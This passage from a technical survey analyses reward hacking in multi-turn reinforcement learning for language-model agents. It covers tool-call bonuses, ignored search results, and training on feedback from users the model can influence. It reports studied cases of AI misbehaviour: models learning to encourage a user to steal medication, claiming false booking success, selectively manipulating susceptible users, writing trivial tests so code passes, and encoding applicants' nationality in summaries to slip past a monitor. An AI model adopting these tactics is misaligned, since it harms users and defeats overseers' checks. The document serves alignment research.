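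Two of the studies also omitted the usual restraint on how far the policy can drift. Jiang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in their experiments, and their theorem measures KL divergence from the previous round's policy, so even a positive coefficient would allow the model to drift over many rounds. Ren and colleagues left out token-level KL rewards. Neither study tested how the policy behaves when the reward is wrong, because the negotiation tasks rewarded the agent for the deal it reached and the search benchmarks scored task success.

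## Bonuses for intermediate steps in tool-using search agents

A search agent may run twenty queries before it writes an answer, and the simplest form of training rewards only the answer. Zhu and colleagues note that credit becomes harder to assign as interactions get longer. Instead of training a critic, many designers give a small bonus for steps that usually help, such as calling a search tool or finding a relevant page. Whether such a bonus is safe depends largely on whether it still counts in the agent's total reward at the end of the episode.

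### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising each state looks, and adds this to the reward at turn $t$:

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

With $\gamma=1$, the agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it moves back. Over a trajectory of $H$ turns, the additions come to

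$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}F_t=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)=\gamma^{H}\Phi(s_{H+1})-\Phi(s_1).$$

The sum telescopes, so the intermediate potentials cancel, just as the intermediate values do in the performance-difference lemma. If the potential of the final state is zero, the expected return becomes

$$J_\Phi(\pi)=J(\pi)-\mathbb E[\Phi(s_1)].$$

The subtracted term depends only on the opening prompt, so it does not change the ranking of policies. This holds even when replies are random, because the terms cancel on each trajectory before averaging. Shaping of this kind therefore cannot make a safe reward part of a hackable pair. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus for moving between states may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment.

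Suppose a question starts with a potential of 0.2. A good search raises it to 0.7, a poor one then lowers it to 0.6, and the agent answers. With $\gamma=1$, the searches earn +0.5 and −0.1, and the last turn earns the reward for the answer minus 0.6. A correct answer earns 0.8 in total and a wrong one −0.2, so the difference between them is still 1.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that a nonzero potential at the final state can change which outcome an agent prefers. In one example, one end state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If these potentials are kept at the end, the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. Leaving out the bonus on the last move doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end may have equally misleading potentials.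 Grześ instead sets the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that continue.

This matters in practice because search agents often have a limit on calls. Suppose the agent in the example reaches a state with a potential of 0.9 and has an 80% chance of answering correctly. Answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the trainer doesn't reset the potential at the call limit, the agent can earn 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 without answering, by searching until the limit ends the episode.

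Potential-based shaping also has no effect under some training methods. For example, when GRPO scores whole trajectories without a discount, shaping adds the same term, $-\Phi(s_1)$, to every trajectory in the group, and the term cancels. Shaping helps only when training credits each turn with the rewards that follow it. Those rewards then add up to the usual future return minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so a good potential removes some of the noise, much as a critic does. Shaping doesn't correct mistakes in the reward for the answer, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

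### Bonuses the agent keeps

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each tool call earns 0.1, and the agent can make at most 20 calls. The table compares four ways of scoring the same behaviour. In the last column, the potential is 0.1 times the number of calls so far and returns to zero at the end.

| Behaviour | Answer only | 0.1 per call | 0.1 per call if the answer is correct | Potential-based |
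|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 calls, correct answer | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 20 calls, correct answer | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 20 useless calls, wrong answer | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, twenty useless calls and a wrong answer earn more than three calls and a correct answer. Twenty calls and a correct answer earn even more, so the trained agent would only be wasteful if extra calls never affected the answer. But irrelevant results fill up the agent's context and can mislead it. If accuracy falls from 90% after three calls to 50% after twenty, the average reward still rises from 1.2 to 2.5. Training then increases the reward by making the agent less accurate, which is reward hacking.

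Many designers gate the bonus, giving it only when the answer is correct. Gating removes the reward for failure but still encourages needless calls. With the same accuracies, the average reward is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 for three calls and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for twenty, so training still favours the less accurate policy.

A gate limits the loss of accuracy if the total bonus is at most $B$. A policy's average reward is then at most $1+B$ times its accuracy. The policy with the highest average reward gets at least as much reward as the most accurate policy, whose average reward is at least its accuracy. The highest-reward policy therefore has at least $1/(1+B)$ of the best possible accuracy. In the example, $B=2$, so it has at least a third. Without the gate, the bonus can reduce accuracy by up to $B$, so accuracy can fall to zero when $B\ge1$.

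In the potential-based version, the agent still earns 0.1 for each call but loses the total on the last turn. Grześ recalls that researchers encountered the problem before potential-based shaping existed, when agents kept returning to a rewarded area because leaving it carried no penalty. The long horizon causes the problem here because it lets the agent collect the same bonus repeatedly. This would happen even if the tools were perfectly predictable.

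### Potentials for language model agents

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to search agents. It rewards each segment of reasoning and tool use according to how much it raises a teacher model's log-likelihood of the correct answer. A query that finds the right page earns a reward, and repeating it should earn almost nothing.

*TIPS* describes this guidance as policy-invariant, but that holds only under the condition on the final state. The increases alone add up to the teacher's final log-likelihood minus its initial one. Training must also subtract the final log-likelihood, or it rewards the agent for giving the teacher good evidence even when the agent's own answer is wrong.

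*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang) rewards each turn based on changes in the model's own beliefs, so it needs no separate reward model. But if those beliefs serve as a potential, the starting potential also depends on the policy, and a model could score higher by being less confident at the start. Trainers can avoid this by holding the potential fixed during each update.

*IG-Search* (2026), which also rewards search queries for the information they gain, reports an average exact-match score of 43.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter model. That is 1.6 points above the best method that gives one score per trajectory and 0.9 above another step-level method. The reward also distinguishes between queries when every sampled answer is wrong, when a reward for the answer alone teaches the model nothing. These are gains in learning efficiency. To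 test whether the potential form protects against hacking, researchers could give two agents the same bonus, one in the ordinary form and one in the potential form, and compare their accuracy as the bonus grows.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the finite-horizon theorem for a harness, the software that controls how an agent uses a language model. The language model's weights stay fixed, and its random outputs count as part of the environment. But the experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the final result, so they do not test how well shaping works.

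*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any reinforcement learning system that uses feedback from a language model should put that feedback in potential form or justify not doing so. That seems a sensible default. Yang and colleagues warn that every added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, which is true of bonuses the agent keeps. A correctly implemented potential can slow learning if it is a poor guide, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a worse policy.

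### Too little searching and too much

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested a gated bonus directly. Their agent is a judge, which reads a question and two long answers, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature, and picks the better answer. For the training data, a language model wrote one answer with a source document and the other without it, and the first counted as better. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO on 27,000 such pairs. Its reward was

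$$\mathcal R=\mathcal R_{\text{EM}}+\operatorname{sign}(\mathcal R_{\text{EM}})\cdot\lambda\,\mathcal R_{\text{tool}}.$$

$\mathcal R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so the sign function acts as the gate. $\mathcal R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards choosing an appropriate tool, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The total bonus is at most 0.5, so by the bound above, a judge that maximised this reward would keep at least two thirds of the best possible accuracy.

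When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the judge searched excessively in both training and evaluation. They call this reward hacking and suggest that the judge received too much reward for its choice of tools when its verdict was wrong. This is plausible, but their evidence is the reward curves and the excess searches, and excess searching alone is only inefficiency. To establish hacking, one would also want to see accuracy fall as the total reward rose.

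With no tool bonus, the judge wrote shorter responses, avoided the tools and guessed from what it had learned in earlier training, and its performance dropped noticeably. The judge failed to find a policy that would have earned more reward, which can't be reward hacking in the sense used here because the reward was simply the accuracy of the verdict. A bonus for tool use can fix that kind of failure, so designers are reluctant to give bonuses up.

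Hu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference when they doubled the size of the gated bonus, $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 1. The two versions averaged 89.6% and 86.9% accuracy. Neither figure matches the 91.3% in their main results, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

Step rewards can also lower performance in agents that answer questions or serve customers. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for retrieving relevant results. Raising this reward worsened final performance and hardly affected the training curves. The study concludes that the reward for the answer was enough to teach the model to write good queries.

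Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained a customer service agent with a simulated user. Sensible-looking rewards for each turn lowered its performance by up to 14 percentage points. They attribute this to rewards that did not match what separated good attempts from bad ones, so training sometimes pushed the agent in the wrong direction. They now set the rewards by analysing which events in recorded attempts distinguish success from failure. On their diagnosis, the loss came from misdirected credit, and the agent need not have learned to exploit the bonuses.

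### Searches whose results the agent ignores

An agent can also misuse search tools even without a bonus for each call. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) defines tool-call hacking as earning a high reward for valid tool calls and correct answers while the agent's reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. The usual reward for search agents is a weighted average of a format score and an answer score, so an agent that searches, ignores the results and answers from memory gets the same reward as one that uses the evidence.

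Part of their evidence comes from retraining an existing system, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and the usual reward. Web searches then made up 94.6% of the agent's calls, and only 3.2% of calls opened the pages it had found. On five of seven question-answering benchmarks, the retrained agent scored 2.4 to 3.2 points lower than the version with fewer tools. The agent clearly failed to learn when to use each tool, but this could be ordinary inefficiency, since an agent that relies on one tool may still read everything that tool returns.

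A better test is to change the results and see whether the agent notices. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information, while the agent trained with their method marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. This test comes much closer to showing tool-call hacking because it checks whether the agent's reasoning depends on the evidence. Ma and colleagues say the pattern was consistent across queries, but they show only one example and don't report how often it occurred.

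Their method, also called Proof-of-Use, labels every piece of evidence with an identifier. After each search, the agent has to say whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it used. The reward is the average of three scores:

- A citation score, which is +1 for a valid and consistent citation and −1 otherwise, averaged over the steps.
- An evidence score, which measures whether the agent's "helpful" verdict becomes less likely when the trainer replaces the cited text with something irrelevant. If the verdict was "not helpful", the trainer inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards the agent for changing its mind.
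- An answer score, which at first depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer and later mostly on whether the answer is correct.

Because the citation score is an average, an agent earns no more for twenty searches than for one. But it receives that score even when its final answer is wrong. Late in training, a correct answer from memory earns about 1/3, while a wrong answer after one properly cited search, with an evidence score of 0.5, earns (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Ma and colleagues want answers based on evidence, so some preference for searching is deliberate, but their reward can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. The evidence score also tests only the agent's verdict on the evidence, so an agent could learn to give sensible verdicts and then ignore the evidence in its answer. And since the inserted passages need not be true, the score may reward the agent for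 trusting plausible but false passages.

The Proof-of-Use agent beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven benchmarks, by 4.2 to 10.6 points according to a language model judge. When Ma and colleagues added a useless tool, the Proof-of-Use agent's score on one set of biomedical questions fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Proof-of-Use also started from worked examples by GPT-5, although training on those examples alone gave poor results. These comparisons show that the agent answers better and handles distractions better, but they don't measure how often either agent ignores its evidence.

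### Detailed criteria with a single score

Designers can make a reward more informative without rewarding every step. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates how detailed the criteria are from how often the agent receives a reward. GPT-5 read recorded conversations between users and tool-using assistants and wrote a checklist for each user request. One item is whether the assistant suggested a cheaper van when the payment exceeded the user's budget. During training, another language model checks after every step which items the agent has met.

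In CM2, the agent receives a checklist item's weight as reward when that item changes from unmet to met, and the weights for each request add up to 1. Repeating a useful call therefore adds no reward. This resembles potential-based shaping, with the weighted share of completed items as the potential, except that the agent keeps the final value. CM2 has no separate reward for the outcome, so the checklist serves as the proxy for success, and training on a flawed checklist would produce bad behaviour.

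Zhang and colleagues compared training with one score for the whole conversation, one for each user request, and one for each step. Scoring each step gave the fastest progress at first, but training then collapsed earlier and more severely. With a single score per conversation, the model improved more slowly but kept improving. The researchers attribute the collapse to noise in the judge's decisions and the simulated tools, which enters training more often when every step has its own score. Averaging over a conversation smooths out some of this noise.

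The collapse doesn't look like reward hacking, because the checklist score itself fell. An agent that had learned to fool the judge would have kept a high score while its real performance dropped. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, suggest that noise can also lead to hacking. They report that learned models that score individual reasoning steps may suffer severe reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and that rewards for the final outcome can work better.

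The version of CM2 with one score per conversation also improved results on benchmarks that did not use the checklists. Compared with further supervised training on the same data, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.4% to 26.8% on τ²-Bench and from 13.5% to 27.5% on a set of web search tasks. So the higher checklist scores reflected at least some real improvement. Zhang and colleagues did not run these benchmarks on the versions that scored each request or step, and they did not look for cases where the agent satisfied a checklist item without helping the user.

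## Training on feedback from users whom the model can influence

The judge that scores CM2's agent uses the same checklist at the end of a conversation as at the start, but human users can change during a conversation. A customer who rates an assistant after ten turns may be calmer, worse informed or easier to please than at the start, and the assistant may have caused the change.

In a bandit, the rater is part of the fixed context. A single reply can flatter or mislead its rater, but $r(x,y)$ already includes that effect, which ends with the episode. In a multi-turn dialogue, the effect also changes how the user judges everything that follows.

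### The user's mind as part of the state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation with a dynamic reward MDP. Besides the usual state $s$, it has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers whatever affects the user's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both:

$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

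The reward $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ depends on $\theta$, so the same message can earn different rewards from the same person at different turns.

Some changes in $\theta$ just shift all of a user's ratings equally. If cheerful customers add a star to every rating, cheerfulness is a context-only offset. Over several turns, this offset rewards the assistant for cheering people up. A change in beliefs or standards can also reverse which of two replies the user prefers.

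In one of their examples, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a believer, so each later one earns 100. Showing him theories for $H$ steps therefore earns $100(H-2)$ in total. If doing nothing earns 0, showing him theories earns more when $H$ is at least 3.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic problems in which one action changes the user permanently. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, influencing the user is optimal over a long enough horizon. So the damage comes from an action-dependent next state together with a long horizon, and it doesn't require unpredictable replies. (A later section covers short-horizon training as a remedy.)

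### Which version of the user has the true reward?

Adding $\theta$ to the state does not determine what the system should do for Bob. Before his conversion, he would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, but afterwards he would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal under every reward function the user could come to have. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP only after someone chooses which of these reward functions to use at each step, and the paper compares eight ways to choose.

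| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Convert him |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Convert him |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, if the system leaves his development unchanged | Do nothing |
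| Myopic reward | Bob now, ignoring later steps | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designers choose | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Do nothing |

The objectives that protect Bob have drawbacks in other cases. If he had started out as a believer, the initial reward would favour keeping him one, even if he later began to doubt. Maximising the initial reward can also make someone miserable. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and the system pushes him into it anyway. The constrained objective amounts to an absolute occupancy constraint on the user's mind, and it often permits only inaction. ParetoUD also often permits only inaction. It resembles the proposal by Marklund and colleagues to compare an agent with having no agent, except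 that every possible version of the user has to approve.

The numbers alone don't determine the right objective. With the same rewards, Bob could be a pupil who hates mathematics until a tutor gets him through the first lesson, and many people would approve of the tutor's influence.

Under any definition of reward hacking that compares a proxy with a true reward, the same behaviour can be a success or a failure depending on which of Bob's judgements is the true reward. Suppose the proxy is the rating he gives at each step. If his real-time judgement is also the true reward, the proxy is perfect and nothing the system does counts as hacking. If the true reward is his initial judgement, converting him raises the proxy return over ten steps from 0 to 800 and lowers the true return from 0 to −1,000, so the two rewards are a hackable pair. The theorems about hackable pairs and occupancy penalties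 still apply, but only after the designers have chosen a true reward.

False beliefs are easier to deal with than changed tastes, because beliefs can be checked against facts that the system can't change by talking. A customer who rated an assistant highly because they believed it had booked a flight would presumably withdraw the rating after learning that it hadn't.

### Learning to please simulated users

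*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when training rewards a model for user approval. The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and used four simulated settings.

| Setting | Turns | Why bad behaviour gets good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
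| Therapy | 1 | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage it |
| Political questions | 1 | The user wants agreement | To agree with even extreme views |
| Booking | 2 | The user can't see that the booking tool failed | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | A user who takes the risk enjoys it and rates later messages higher | To leave out the risks |

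Another language model played each user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples and so doesn't need DPO's pairs. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

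Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory. Training three sizes of Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters, also increased problematic behaviour.

Only the advice setting clearly shows influence as a transition effect. The assistant's message affects whether the user starts an activity such as smoking or gambling, and that experience changes the user's later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic because the harmful action reliably leads to a good experience. The therapy and political settings are contextual bandits, in which the model exploits a fixed weakness in the rater. In the booking setting, the main problem is that part of the state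 is hidden from the user. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour feedback gaming, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user.

They also tried conversations of up to ten turns. Training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak optimiser, and Carroll's theorem gives some reason to expect more influence with a better one, but the experiments provide no evidence that longer conversations are worse.

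### Targeting the susceptible few

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who reward harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to behave badly towards those users while behaving responsibly towards everyone else.

Training can reward harmful replies even when few users are susceptible, because a policy can respond differently to different contexts. Suppose, with made-up ratings, that a harmful reply gets 9 from susceptible users and 2 from others, while a responsible reply gets 5 and 8. A model that can't tell the users apart gets a higher average rating from the harmful reply only if more than 60% of users are susceptible, but a model that can tell them apart gains by giving the harmful reply to just the susceptible users, however few there are.

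In the main experiment, the model could identify susceptible users from a profile that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, it could also use other clues. It learned the harmful behaviour even faster when susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. When there was no profile and the opening messages contained few clues, the model had difficulty telling users apart in one turn but could do so easily in two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to find out which users were susceptible during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

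Later turns also matter because the assistant's first message affects what the user reveals, and the assistant can use that information even if the user's mind hasn't changed.

Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often barely changed, even when every simulated user was susceptible. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. This makes sense because the benchmark prompts don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

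Mixing ordinary safety data into training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

Filtering worked better. Before training, GPT-4o-mini removed the conversations it judged harmful. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter could see every failed tool call, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

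### Approval from real users

In 2025, two companies reported on training with real users' feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

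Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later. As in the simulations, the usual checks missed the problem, but here the behaviour was widespread enough for people to notice quickly.

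Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Llama model to get heart-emoji reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers fitted a reward model to predict them and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, a small weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%. A larger weight raised it by 28% but also lowered the helpfulness score more.

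When training put too much weight on hearts from users, the model kept ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so the reward model may have credited the farewell for hearts that reflected the user's mood. This is good evidence that a model can game real users' ratings, but not that it can influence users over several turns, since training scored single replies.

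Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline.

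Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said the words weren't really theirs. A rating collected before the regret would record the opposite judgement, which is the conflict between real-time and final reward in Carroll's model. But the study is observational, so it can't show that training on ratings caused these conversations, and Sharma and colleagues note that users may simply want to defer to the assistant.

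### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Multi-turn training can also use the listener's state to discourage deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, define belief misalignment as

$$\frac1n\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the true facts, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's $n$ messages, and the double bars denote the sum of the errors over all facts. If a house has no garage and a buyer goes from 50% to 90% sure that it has one, the bracket grows by 0.4. The measure therefore covers misleading hints and omissions as well as false statements. A lie that the speaker later corrects adds nothing, because the measure uses only the first and last beliefs.

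Across 60 dialogues, this measure correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for counting deceptive messages. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
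| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the 77.6% reduction they report. They say performance did not suffer significantly, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. The run's label, "PPO-min-deception", suggests that it optimised only the deception penalty, which would explain the drop in task reward. Supervised training reduced deception less but left the task reward unchanged, so a developer might reasonably prefer it.

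In Carroll's terms, Abdulhai and colleagues use a privileged standard, the true facts about the house. This avoids much of the ambiguity about whose judgement counts, but it requires the trainer to know those facts. It also wouldn't stop a seller from using only true statements to persuade a buyer to want a larger house than she had planned.

### When the weakness belongs to the simulator

The buyer in that experiment was another language model, which was told to play the part and had no reason to suspect deception. In three of their four settings, Williams and colleagues used the same Llama model they were training to play the user. The trained policy may have learned what makes Llama give high ratings when it plays a gullible patient, and real patients might react differently. Williams and colleagues argue that a few real users probably do give such feedback, and that a few are enough.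 They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators. That study makes the general concern more credible, but it doesn't validate the particular strategies in the simulations.

A policy can learn to exploit a simulated user without learning anything about people. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained tool-using agents with the same simulated user at two sampling temperatures, which control how varied its replies are. With the nearly deterministic user, training rewards kept rising while the agent's real ability at the task got worse. The agent had learned to exploit predictable phrasing, for instance to draw out extra hints. The more varied replies at the higher temperature made this harder, although such randomness is a problem for DPO's loss.

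*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that models trained on simulated audiences for sales, elections and social media performed better but also behaved worse. Agreement between several such simulations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the language models playing the audience could share a weakness that people lack, and all the experiments could then produce the same misleading result. Simulations can also miss influence that works on real people, for example if the simulated user never changes her mind.

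Researchers have begun to measure the gap between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in τ-bench, looking at how they behaved and how they judged the agent. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's later work with people, and describes itself as the first systematic study of that question.

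*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators often agree with a model's mistakes and that the model can exploit this agreement for reward. It proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users, which should prevent policies from exploiting quirks that only simulators have. But if real users reward flattery, an accurate simulator will reward it too, and the flattery a policy learns will work better on people.

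## Optimising one step at a time to prevent multi-step reward hacking

Bob, the user in the previous section, dislikes the first conspiracy theory he sees. A system trained only on his next reaction would never show it to him, because training would not credit that step with the rewards that follow. The bandit model therefore also limits what a policy can gain by setting up later rewards. COBALT trains on one step at a time to save computation, while *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does so as a safety measure.

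MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means that training ignores later rewards. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return and at least two of its steps are necessary but not sufficient alone. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

### Judging the future instead of measuring it

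At turn $t$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$\tilde r(s_t,a)+\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{H}\gamma^{k-t}\,\tilde r(s_k,a_k)\right].$$

MONA replaces the measured future with a judgement:

$$\tilde r(s_t,a)+r^A(s_t,a).$$

The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

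In the earlier refund example, if half of customers write back, ordinary training teaches the assistant to continue, because the proxy return is 1.5 for continuing and 1 for closing the ticket. Under MONA, an overseer who knows that a follow-up is really worth 0.5 gives continuing an approval of 0.25, so the assistant learns to close the ticket. The overseer doesn't need to know that the proxy is wrong, and the overseer could overestimate the value of continuing almost fourfold without changing the result.

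The critics in ArCHer and IterPO learn from measured returns instead, so accurate ones would teach the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can still produce competent policies. If the approval reward $r^A$ is the expected value of the next state under an expert policy $\pi$, the MONA objective is $Q^\pi$, and the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the trained policy. These theorems measure success by the same reward that training uses, so they do not show that the policy is safe. If that reward is a faulty proxy, approval that perfectly predicted future proxy rewards would reproduce the hack.

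### Tests on code, loans and a camera

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, and the only difference was that ordinary training also used the code reward to train the test-writing step.

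Farquhar and colleagues used 649 training problems and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. (Farquhar and colleagues show these scores only as training curves.)

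MONA's reward did not favour thorough tests. Ten copies of one correct test would score as well as ten different correct ones, and might score better in practice, since simple tests are easier to get right. MONA removed the extra reward the model could get from trivial tests, and the model kept its existing habit of writing varied ones. The experiment doesn't show that the model would keep this habit through much longer training.

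The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones always counted as correct, and this matched the decision supported by the applicant's finances 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

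In five runs, ordinary training pushed the decision reward above 0.4 while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers switched only the nationality in each application, the model's score fell sharply, because it had encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. One summary described a Welsh teacher as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an English teacher with the same finances mentioned "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching nationality made little difference.

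To check whether the hack used both steps, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. The copy exploited the hidden information nearly as well as the trained model when the summaries came from early in ordinary training. The trained model had a larger advantage later in training, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

In another run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach a model a hidden code, but it does not show that the monitor caused the model to learn one.

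The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4×4 grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers wanted it to deliver only one box, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. For approval, the researchers took a policy that delivered one box and used its value function, calculated from the designers' intended reward.

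An agent that optimised one step at a time learned the intended behaviour. As the optimisation horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. Adding noise to the approval made short-horizon agents less successful, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without hacking.

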